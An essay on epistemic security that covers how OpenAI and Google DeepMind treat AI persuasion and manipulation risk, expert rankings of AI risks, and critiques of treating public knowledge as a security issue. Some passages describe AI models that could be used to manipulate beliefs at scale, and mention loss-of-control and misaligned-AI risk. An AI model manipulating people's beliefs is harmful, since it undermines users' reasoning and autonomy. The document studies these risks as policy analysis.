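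### How do AI companies treat persuasion?

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its most serious risks. Its Preparedness Framework, released in late 2023, sets out how it tests models for severe dangers. OpenAI described the framework then as tracking four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model would reach the "Critical" level of persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

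The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks only three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Persuasion is not among them, nor is it among the new "research categories" for risks that might qualify later. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

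OpenAI's reason was that the framework covers a particular kind of severe harm and persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria: a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits the last one least well, because a slow decline in public reasoning isn't immediate and it is hard to show in advance that it would be irreversible. The decision is therefore consistent with the criteria, but the criteria tend to exclude the gradual harm that Kokotajlo and others had in mind.

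Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and said that a role for society "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

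By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* reports the change but wrongly credits it to OpenAI.

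OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks, so regulation may explain the return better than a change of mind. OpenAI also still uses the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it used that framework to say that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

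"Harmful manipulation" is narrower than the worries about dependence. Google DeepMind's threshold covers what somebody could do on purpose with a very manipulative model. A model well below that threshold could still cause the same unintentional mistake across a whole government, or leave its users worse at thinking for themselves. Researchers at the same company described both risks, among others, a few months later.

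## Should work on catastrophic risk give epistemic security priority?

AI companies have gone back and forth on whether persuasion belongs among their most serious risks. People who fund or do research on global catastrophic risks face a similar decision about epistemic security as a whole, because money spent on local newspapers can't also pay for vaccine research. Seger argued in 2023 that they should make epistemic security a priority.

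She argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle the risks it faces is rising, so her argument doesn't depend on public reasoning being dire or getting much worse.

More dangerous technology is the obvious reason the threshold would rise. A country that faces only floods and ordinary flu can tolerate a lot of rumour and distrust. If a small laboratory could make a far worse virus, the same country would need to spot outbreaks sooner and get more people to cooperate to stay as safe as before.

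### How better reasoning can still fall behind

The argument is easier to check with two variables, which Seger does not use. Let *E* be the level of epistemic security a society has and *T* the level it needs. The danger is *T* − *E*, which is negative when the society has more than it needs.

Suppose that on an invented scale *E* starts at 60 and *T* at 50, so there is a surplus of 10. Over the next 20 years schools improve, fact-checkers get faster, and *E* rises to 66. Meanwhile new weapons and engineered diseases push *T* up to 75. The danger is now

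*T* − *E* = 75 − 66 = 9.

People reason better than they did, but the society has still gone from a surplus of 10 to a deficit of 9. *E* would have had to rise by 15 points instead of 6 to avoid a deficit.

This makes the argument hard to refute with the usual sceptical evidence. A finding that deepfakes changed few votes in 2024 is evidence about *E*, but Seger's argument would hold even if *E* were rising. She wrote in a 2022 article that *E* had already risen in one respect, because good information had never been so easy to get.

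Other versions of the case do depend on things getting worse. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative interview, Trond Arne Undheim said the 2023 paper was about "escalating threats" to epistemic security. The abstract of Seger's 2026 report for Demos describes epistemic security as "ever more difficult to defend". Both could be right, in which case the gap is widening from both ends. But neither a large number of fakes nor a quiet election is evidence of whether *T* is rising.

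### Can anyone measure the gap?

For vaccination, something quite like *T* can be calculated. In the earlier example, where each case would infect 2.5 others if nobody were immune, an outbreak shrinks once coverage passes 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60%. If each case would infect five others, coverage has to pass 80%. Suppose a government could persuade 65% of people to get vaccinated ten years ago and can persuade 70% today. It could have stopped the less infectious disease then and still could, but it would fail against the more infectious one even though it has become more persuasive.

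Most hazards have no formula like this. There is no agreed measure of *T* for a nuclear crisis or a dangerous AI system, or of *E* for a whole society. Labarre's index, which is meant to measure the health of a news environment, might cover part of *E*, but it doesn't include a threshold for how healthy the environment needs to be.

A single number would also hide differences between largely unrelated abilities. In a pandemic, millions of people have to trust health advice for months, while in a nuclear crisis, a few officials have to tell a real attack warning from a false one in minutes. If each task required a score of 50, a country that scored 30 on the first and 90 on the second would average 60 and appear prepared for both, but it would handle a pandemic badly.

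The word "threshold" may be misleading. An epidemic has a real threshold that separates growth from decline, but climate policy has no obvious equivalent. A slightly better-informed public probably gets slightly lower emissions, wherever it starts. If most hazards work like that, nothing special happens when *T* overtakes *E*, and Seger's argument becomes the more modest claim that good public reasoning is worth more when the dangers are greater. That claim is still plausible, but it is less urgent than a warning that society is slipping below the level it needs.

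Researchers could make some progress by taking one hazard at a time and comparing what people would have to do, how many of them and how quickly, with what people did in the last emergency of that kind. Until somebody does this for more than vaccination, the claim that *T* has risen faster than *E* is only a reasonable guess.

### Lowering the threshold instead

Technology can also lower *T*. Suppose better ventilation and air filters halved the spread of the more infectious disease, so that each case would infect 2.5 others instead of five. The share of people who need the vaccine would fall from 80% to 60%, and the government that can persuade 70% would succeed without persuading anyone else.

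Seger's 2022 article mentions asteroid deflection as a recent advance, and deflecting an asteroid with one or two rockets would also require little cooperation from the public. Even vaccines require less cooperation in one way, since attending two appointments is easier than staying at home for a year.

So a society with a deficit of 9 can raise *E* to 75, lower *T* to 66, or do some of each. A rising *T* is an equally good reason to work on the hazards directly. At the conference where Seger presented her paper, Sofya Lebedeva spoke about better biosecurity training for laboratory scientists, which is a way of keeping *T* down. Undheim called Lebedeva's suggestions "simple fixes for an important problem". He may be too optimistic, but it is clear who would need the training and which hazard it is meant to reduce.

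Supporters of epistemic security can reply that lowering *T* usually takes a collective decision too. Someone has to fund the air filters or make the training compulsory, and a deadlocked legislature may do neither. This is true of some measures, but officials adopt many technical rules without the public noticing.

A better reply is that direct work requires knowing what the hazard is, whereas a society that is good at noticing problems and acting on them has some protection against dangers nobody has thought of. How much weight this deserves depends on how much of the total risk comes from such surprises. Ord estimates that most of the risk this century comes from AI, which many people are already worried about.

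### How do experts rank the danger?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

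The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

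Epistemic security wasn't one of the 24 risks. Its subject matter falls mainly under three of them:

- **False or misleading information**, meaning falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Its average severity was 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.
- **Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality**, meaning personalised AI misinformation that leaves people in separate bubbles with no shared picture of the facts. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 21.6% included this one.
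- **Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale**, meaning deliberate campaigns, together with spying and censorship. It was among the top three worries for 22.1%.

If the experts had spread their three choices each evenly over all 24 risks, 12.5% would have picked each risk. The share who picked loss of consensus reality was well above that and tied with the share for dangerous AI capabilities, although nearly four in five experts didn't pick it. Its severity rating was less striking. It wasn't in the top five, so its average was at most 3.44.

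False information nearly ties with weapons and cyberattacks on average severity, where they scored 3.49, but its chance of causing a catastrophe is much lower, at 12.8% against 21.0%. The experts seem to expect false information to do a lot of moderate and serious damage, with less chance of the very worst. Someone who works on catastrophic risk should care more about the chance of catastrophe than about average severity.

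Even that figure needs careful reading, because the bar for "catastrophic" was fairly low. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published with the results, covers ten kinds of harm, and experts were told to use the highest level that applied to any of them. More than a million deaths would count as catastrophic, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

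One expert argued that worldwide scams already far exceed $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. By that reasoning, ordinary fraud is enough to count as a catastrophe. Another expert could have given the same rating because they expected a worldwide collapse of trust that killed nobody. Seger's argument is about whether poor public reasoning makes *other* disasters more likely, and the ratings don't separate that effect from the harm poor reasoning does directly.

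The low bar probably explains most of the difference from earlier forecasts. Barnes guessed in 2021 that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as great a threat as ordinary alignment failure. In the Delphi study, misaligned AI had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, only a third higher than the chance for false information. Barnes was considering humanity's whole future, and $100 billion is very little on that scale.

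The panel was also gloomy in general, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Treating those risks as independent would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they didn't ask about that overall chance and catastrophes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Only 71 of the 272 panel members claimed expertise in false information, and people who choose to work on a problem probably think it is a big one.

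The experts differed widely in their written comments. One made roughly the risk-factor argument, writing that markets, democracies and international law can't function without a shared reality, and that losing it would dissolve "the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes".

Another expert doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable to false information. The expert argued that people already know little about most subjects and already get misinformation from sources such as television news, so the extra harm from AI "actually has a ceiling". Simon and colleagues made a similar point about demand for misinformation. The disagreement is partly about time. Even if the harm is limited this year, trust could still decline slowly over 30 years, and a five-year forecast can't show whether it will.

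### Where would the next million pounds do most good?

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, concludes that risks this large call for stronger controls, enforceable rules and more international coordination. This doesn't help a funder choose between media literacy lessons and laboratory security, though it may be good advice about AI in general.

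Saeri and colleagues are clear about this. They asked how bad each risk was, who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They did not ask which remedies would work or how much they would cost, so their ranking is one of perceived danger. People who choose between global problems usually apply three tests:

- **Importance:** how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
- **Neglectedness:** how little are other people already doing about it?
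- **Tractability:** how much of the problem would extra effort solve?

A ranking of harms mostly helps in judging how important a problem is. Epistemic security looks important because people need reliable information to deal with almost any danger. Undheim called it a "fix all" strategy and thought it might make sense for humanity to invest heavily in it.

But slightly reducing every risk can lower the total less than moderately reducing one. By the multiplier formula and Ord's estimates, cutting every existential risk by a hundredth would lower the total by about 0.17 percentage points, while cutting the risk from AI alone by a fiftieth would lower it by 0.2. Work on epistemic security is therefore worth funding only if it is reasonably effective or cheap, and nobody knows how effective it is.

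**Epistemic security is much less neglected than most catastrophic risks.** Social networks, fact-checkers, election regulators, universities and intelligence agencies all work on misinformation. Demos has produced a plan for Britain's information supply chain. A guide to the OECD's principles for supporting media recommends that policymakers include epistemic security in their digital, research and education strategies. An existential-risk funder who gives another £1 million to fact-checking is adding to work that many others already do.

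Most people working on AI misinformation worry about elections, public health and scams. Far fewer ask whether the public would believe a real warning of a nuclear strike, or whether ministers who rely on the same chatbot would all make the same mistake. If any part of the subject is neglected, it is probably these questions.

The case for priority is weakest on tractability. Seger wrote in 2026 that epistemic insecurity is "not intractable", and that the seven areas for action from the Demos workshops make it tractable because "they tell us where to start". Knowing where to start is useful, but it doesn't establish how much a given amount of money would achieve.

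Some remedies do work on a small scale, as Costello's chatbot did against conspiracy theories, but those that Hoes and colleagues tested made people doubt true claims too. There is little evidence that any programme has made a whole country better at telling good sources from bad ones, and still less that it went on to handle an emergency better as a result. (Some remedies could also have political costs. Seger discussed the possible harms of "securitising" knowledge on the podcast *Futurized* in 2024.)

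Experts in the Delphi study judged that, with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. None of the three information risks was among the five. The experts thought these efforts would lower the figure for false information from 12.8% to between 5% and 10%, but they didn't say what the efforts would be, and each expert may have imagined something different. At least one was much more pessimistic and doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years.

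The three tests can give a very different answer from a ranking of harms. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that a small increase in spending has a proportionally small effect:

| Problem | Risk removed by solving all of it | Share solved by doubling spending | Current spending | Risk removed by an extra £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic security as a whole | 1 percentage point | 5% | £1 billion | 0.00005 points |
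| One specific hazard | 0.2 points | 20% | £20 million | 0.002 points |
| A neglected part of epistemic security | 0.1 points | 20% | £10 million | 0.002 points |

An extra £1 million for epistemic security (the first row) increases spending by a thousandth, so it removes 1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 points of risk. The same amount for the specific hazard (the second row) increases spending by a twentieth and removes 40 times as much risk, even though epistemic security as a whole is five times as important. Other numbers could reverse the order, but an expert who ranked the problems by harm alone would put epistemic security first either way.

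The third row is only a tenth as important as the first, but money spent there does as much good as money spent on the specific hazard. This suggests that "epistemic security" is too broad to prioritise. A funder who cares about catastrophes has little reason to pay for more general work on misinformation, but might have good reason to pay for a way to authenticate emergency alerts, or for drills where officials must act on a true warning that looks fake.

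Narrow projects are also easier to test. A government could send some regions a practice alert that includes a simple way to verify it, send other regions an ordinary one, and count how many people in each group could later tell a real alert from an imitation. A large and lasting difference would be evidence that the project is tractable, and the broader cause still lacks such evidence.

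## Is it wise to treat public knowledge as a matter of security?

A way to check whether an emergency alert is genuine would be useful whether or not people called misinformation a security problem. The label matters more when a government has to decide which department is in charge, what powers it needs and whom it is defending against. Critics worry that epistemic security takes its approach, as well as part of its name, from fields such as national security and cybersecurity.

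### What does the word "security" do?

The critics mostly draw on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and an audience accepts this. Measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or detention without trial, then start to look necessary. The theory applies even when the threat is real, because it is about what people can do once they describe the threat this way. Later scholars added that securitisation can happen without a dramatic announcement, when officials set up watchlists and monitoring systems and leave them in place.

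Wæver meant the theory partly as a warning to well-meaning academics who wanted to call poverty and pollution security issues. Doing so might draw more attention to these problems, but it might also lead people to think in terms of "us and them", which doesn't help much with pollution.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply the theory to people who study existential risk. Tom Hobson works at CSER, so some of the criticism comes from the institution where much of the work on epistemic security began. Hobson and Corry complain that researchers in the field treat security as obviously good, and so use the word for more and more subjects as if it were neutral. Their examples are Seger's 2022 article, which does this for the spread of knowledge, and Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which does it for scientific research.

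Bostrom hypothesises that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation, for instance by letting almost anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. He described a possible defence in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send the police or a drone to stop anyone who seems dangerous. This is a thought experiment about a world that may not exist, but Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications that mentions worldwide real-time surveillance.

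Hobson and Corry see this as the most dramatic sign so far of where careless use of security language can lead. They distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, like a missile on its way, from risks, which are conditions that make some future harm possible. Such conditions always exist, so governments that use emergency measures against risks as well as threats have no obvious point at which to stop. Hobson and Corry also fear that a small security elite would decide what "humanity" needs and pass off its own interests as everyone's.

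The point about risks applies especially well to epistemic security, which concerns a risk factor and is therefore even further from the final harm than most risks. Unlike a war, the effort to counter rumours will never reach an end at which a government can declare victory.

Grouping Seger with Bostrom is rather harsh, though. In the 2022 article, Seger compares epistemic security with national and financial security and describes it as "keeping knowledge safe". She wants technology that helps people cooperate, makes disinformation harder to spread and makes good information easier to find. She doesn't ask for surveillance or emergency powers. On Wæver's theory, this is at most half of a securitisation, since she identifies a threat but proposes no exceptional measures. People have also talked about "food security" for decades without handing food policy to the military.

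More recent British proposals come closer to what Hobson and Corry fear. According to Horton, the CETaS researchers who asked for an AI crisis strategy want the government to monitor AI information threats and set severity thresholds for escalating its response. They also want formal data-sharing arrangements with AI companies so that officials can intervene quickly. Thresholds could restrain a government as well as empower it, because they could stop a minister from declaring an emergency over an embarrassing story. But this would work only if someone outside the government could check whether events had crossed the threshold.

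### A shared environment

In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Buzzell examines "cognitive security", the use of state power to defend against information threats. He says states are already doing this, and asks what they may do and what they should try to protect. He leaves the wider debate about securitisation to others, but in much of the dissertation he tries to find a less warlike description of the goal.

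Buzzell first considers the objection that it is paternalistic for a state to manage what people read. A policy is paternalistic if it interferes with somebody's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Seat belt laws are the usual example. He argues that most information policies aren't like this, because people share the information environment and depend on each other's use of it. Similarly, stopping a factory from polluting a river isn't paternalism towards the people downstream. But he thinks some stronger measures, such as training widely used AI models to refuse certain requests, could be paternalistic and would need a better justification.

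Buzzell also needs to explain what the state should protect, because a policy can answer the charge of paternalism and still be unwise. He starts from how much people take for granted. Someone who looks up a disease on Wikipedia relies on the people who wrote the page, on the browser and search engine, and on the people who would notice if somebody had tampered with either. Nobody can check all of this. Buzzell borrows an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Someone who decides that search engines can't be trusted at all loses more than someone who believes one false story about a vaccine, because they lose a way of finding out about thousands of things.

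So a government should consider how a policy will affect the hinges, as an army should consider civilian casualties. Some of Buzzell's examples suggest that governments often don't. In 2023 Canada's intelligence service used social media posts in the style of Soviet posters to warn the public about Russian disinformation, and people quickly compared the campaign to propaganda. In April 2022 the US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board to advise its agencies. Critics attacked it as a threat to free speech, and the government suspended it within weeks, then later closed it.

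Buzzell then borrows the distinction between "shallow" and "deep" ecology from the philosopher Arne Naess. A shallow approach cleans up pollution, while a deep one changes the economic arrangements that produce it. Removing false posts is a shallow approach because it doesn't deal with whatever made them believable, and people banned from a platform often move to more extreme sites. Buzzell would rather look at root causes, such as the few companies that control most of the places where people talk. He suggests considering new regulators, public access to important datasets and better preservation of archives.

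The pollution model suits the subject better than the battlefield model, because pollution doesn't require an enemy. The vaccine researcher who says something slightly alarmist and the newspaper with a misleading headline can both do damage without taking a side. Policy may be heading in this direction. The Usher Institute (2026) reports that research and policy are increasingly focused on making the wider information environment more resilient, rather than on sorting content into misinformation and disinformation.

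But an environmental policy can involve more state power than a security policy. Buzzell favours dealing with root causes even where this means more interference, and reorganising a social network is a much bigger step than deleting a post. A healthy information environment is also harder to define than a healthy river. Biologists can measure how much oxygen a river has and how much its fish need, but there is no agreed measure for public debate. Whoever set the definition would have considerable power over the information environment. Buzzell accepts that any definition would be tentative and would need constant public discussion.

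### Who decides what is reliable?

In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made. According to Buzzell, at least two major platforms filtered discussion of where the virus came from. Facebook dropped its rule in May, when the question was still open. In 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization still couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, though it thought most of the evidence pointed to an animal origin.

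The platforms suppressed discussion of a question that scientists hadn't settled. Buzzell argues that this also undermined the public health work it was supposed to protect, because people who suspected censorship now had evidence of it. American officials had been asking platforms, often informally, to restrict some kinds of content. In 2023 a federal judge ordered many of these officials to stop pressing companies to do so. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they had the right to sue. It didn't decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

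**Doing nothing can be much worse.** For years people in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Buzzell blames Facebook for having too few moderators who knew the language and culture, and the company admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough. We can't know how many lives better moderation would have saved, because the army could have carried out the campaign without Facebook.

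Myanmar is a strong argument for moderation but a poor one for putting security officials in charge of it, because members of the military ran some of the fake accounts. If the government could have removed whatever it considered a threat to national security, it would probably have used that power against the Rohingya and the journalists who reported on them.

Honest moderators also make mistakes, and they make more of them when they look for something rare. Suppose they review 10,000 posts, of which 200 are dangerous falsehoods. They catch 90% of the falsehoods and wrongly remove only 5% of the other posts. They will remove

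200 × 0.90 = 180 dangerous falsehoods and 9,800 × 0.05 = 490 legitimate posts.

If half of the posts were dangerous falsehoods, the same moderators would remove 4,500 falsehoods and only 250 legitimate posts. Removal therefore makes more sense for a narrow target, such as copies of a known scam video, than for everything people say about a new disease. Moderation is even harder in an emergency, because the moderators have less time and the experts may be wrong, as they were about masks in early 2020.

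One response is to avoid having a single judge. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against centralised legal and technical systems that treat AI as a better judge than people, and for many human intermediaries who challenge each other. One mistake then wouldn't mislead everybody, but argument takes time. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, warns of the opposite danger, that Britain has no clear system for settling uncertainty at high-pressure moments and no single institution responsible for keeping reliable information visible.

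These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A country could give one public body the job of quickly publishing what it knows, how sure it is and what it recently got wrong, without letting it remove what others publish. The body would still be influential and could still be wrong, but newspapers and scientists would be free to contradict it.

### Is the field too narrow to make these choices?

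Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER when they wrote their paper, describe existential risk research as elitist. Most of it happens in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of it. They say its dominant approach relies on an unusual moral view that puts enormous value on a future full of technologically enhanced people. They mention "epistemic security" as an example of how readily the field invokes security.

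Cremer and Kemp also warn about the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis by taking emergency powers that mainly protect their own authority. They cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose governments could use more emergency powers, even after accounting for how severe the disasters were. That's only a correlation, and countries that give their leaders such powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

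Cremer and Kemp also argue that disaster research shows mass panic is a myth, while panic among elites is real. Public panic is important to several of Seger's examples. "Myth" seems too strong, since people did stampede at Oxford Circus. A bank run can happen even when everyone acts sensibly, because it makes sense to withdraw your money early if everyone else is withdrawing theirs. But officials who expect the public to panic may keep quiet when they should be explaining what they know, and Southport showed how quickly other people can offer their own explanations when officials don't.

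The objection about moral views does little to weaken the case for epistemic security, because someone with no interest in space colonies or enhanced humans can still want reliable information in the next pandemic.

In one respect, epistemic security is what Cremer and Kemp asked for. They complain that existential-risk researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone, and pay too little attention to how societies become vulnerable and how failures spread between systems. They want more work on what Ord calls risk factors, and a map of how a rumour could bring down a bank and then damage trust in the Treasury is roughly that kind of work.

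The workshops behind the 2020 and 2026 reports, however, relied on experts and other professionals. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge recommendations as well, for example in citizens' assemblies. An assembly could reasonably consider how much the police should say about a suspect after an attack, or whether platforms should slow down viral posts during a riot.

Cremer and Kemp rely on democratic deliberation to keep experts in check, but people who worry about epistemic security think that democratic deliberation is itself in trouble. An assembly avoids some of this problem because its members can question witnesses from different sides and take several weekends to think, though the rest of the country will still hear about its conclusions through the usual news feeds.

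### Did the experts lose our trust first?

The writer Cory Doctorow accepts that AI is an "epistemic disaster" but thinks the crisis began before it. Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, compares AI to an opportunistic infection, which takes hold because the patient's immune system is already weak. In his account, corporate power weakened society by capturing the public agencies that were supposed to sort true claims from false ones.

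Doctorow begins with how little any of us can check. We would need about 200 PhDs to judge the safety of our food, brakes, roofs and medicines, so we rely on expert agencies. Most of us can't assess an agency's science, but we can see whether it considers evidence in public and whether its officials used to work for the companies they regulate. Doctorow thinks the American drug regulator fails this test, and gives the opioid OxyContin as the worst example. He strongly supports vaccines, but thinks it was a mistake to tell doubters that drug companies and their regulators were trustworthy.

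He applies the same idea to scams. People give personal details to a fake bank over the phone partly because real banks also call and demand them before explaining why. It would help to detect cloned voices better, but also for banks to end this practice.

Doctorow's diagnosis fits some of the evidence about trust. During the pandemic, infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted their governments, and conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries. The diagnosis also explains why some technical remedies may not help much. A digital signature can prove that a statement came from the regulator, but people who think the regulator lies will still have no reason to believe it.

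Doctorow goes too far when he calls the whole system of expert agencies "terminally compromised". Agencies differ a lot, and most adults in Britain accepted the vaccines. He also relies on examples and doesn't show how much of people's distrust comes from regulatory capture rather than from other causes, such as politicians who attack honest agencies. A convincing fake could still cause trouble in a country with excellent regulators. Even if Doctorow is right about the cause, it doesn't follow that we should ignore AI, just as doctors treat an opportunistic infection as well as the weak immune system.

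His account does change what counts as success, though. A campaign that persuades people to trust an untrustworthy regulator makes them *less* secure. A good policy would sometimes have to start by changing the government's own behaviour, and security agencies aren't well placed to insist on that.

### Remedies that remove nothing

Supporters of epistemic security can reply that they anticipated several of these objections. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that judgments about reliability will usually benefit from "the input of diverse communities and interest groups", and they warned against narrow fixes. This partly answers the objections, but giving input doesn't let those groups make the decision. Seger and colleagues also wanted ways to detect "adversarial epistemic action", which requires someone to decide whether a post comes from an adversary or from an angry citizen who happens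 to agree with one.

A stronger reply is that many of the proposed remedies censor nothing. Even so, each of them leaves somebody with a decision to make:

| Remedy | What somebody has to decide | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of where content came from | Who can issue trusted signatures | People dismiss genuine footage from a witness who had no signature |
| Faster official information | Which facts are ready to release | Officials publish a mistake or prejudice a trial |
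| Money for local news | Which outlets qualify | Editors avoid criticising the people who fund them |
| Boosting reliable sources | Which sources are reliable | Good work by unknown sources gets less attention |
| Removing false claims | Which claims are false | True or unsettled claims disappear |

Signing videos and releasing official information faster don't require anyone to judge what other people say. A signature shows who published a video and whether anyone has altered it since, but viewers still decide whether to believe the publisher. Releasing official information faster only requires the government to control its own speech, which it has to do anyway.

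Local news is a slightly harder case. Demos (2025) wants the government to support it through media policy. A tax break for every outlet that employs local reporters would leave ministers much less room for favouritism than a grant that depends on "quality".

Boosting some posts is closer to removing others than it sounds. If a news feed has room for ten posts and the platform reserves three places for approved sources, three other posts move down and fewer people see them, even though nobody has censored them. This may be worth it for an evacuation order, but it's much harder to defend for a scientific dispute.

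### Which objections survive?

Security language doesn't have to lead to surveillance and censorship. A government could adopt the first three remedies without emergency powers. People in the field are also aware of the danger. Seger discussed the possible harms of securitising knowledge on a podcast in 2024, when she directed Demos's digital policy hub, but in 2026 she still called epistemic security "an urgent security matter for all nations".

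The objection about enemies is stronger, because the British government's actions provide some evidence for it. Many of Demos's recommendations were domestic, but the government's reply to peers who asked about foreign interference was mainly about foreign threats. The peers' question could explain that focus, but a taskforce under a security minister was always likely to find foreign threats the easiest part of the subject to understand. The researchers' methods may also encourage this focus. Seger notes that the 2026 report used red-teaming and scenario mapping that are routine in national security, and people who spend a day imagining an attacker will naturally think of ways to stop one.

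Constant warnings about enemies could also help those enemies by spreading distrust. Doctorow describes how Vladislav Surkov, an adviser to Vladimir Putin, announced that he was secretly funding some opposition groups but didn't say which, giving Russians reason to suspect them all. Buzzell cites the philosopher Regina Rini's similar argument that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election helped Russia even more because Americans found out about it. If a government keeps warning about hidden bots, people may start to dismiss real neighbours as fake. The experiments in which warnings about misinformation made people doubt true stories suggest that this is a practical problem. Officials should still expose a campaign that is doing damage, but they should say how big it is and avoid exaggerating small ones.

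The question of who decides also remains, though it is much more serious for removing and boosting content than for the other remedies. Bartoszewicz (2024), in *Epistemic Security and the Monopoly on Knowledge*, calls national security a "politically expedient tool". A government under pressure will be tempted to treat an inconvenient claim as a dangerous one, and secrecy makes this hard to detect.

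That's a reason to set limits on any emergency powers before an emergency begins. Not all securitisation theorists oppose such powers in every case. Floyd's *Symposium introduction* summarises a theory of when securitisation is morally permissible. A law on emergency powers over information could require the government to publish every request to remove or demote a post, give its writer a quick appeal to a judge, and end the power after 30 days unless Parliament votes to renew it. The deadline would be especially useful here because rumours will never stop on their own.
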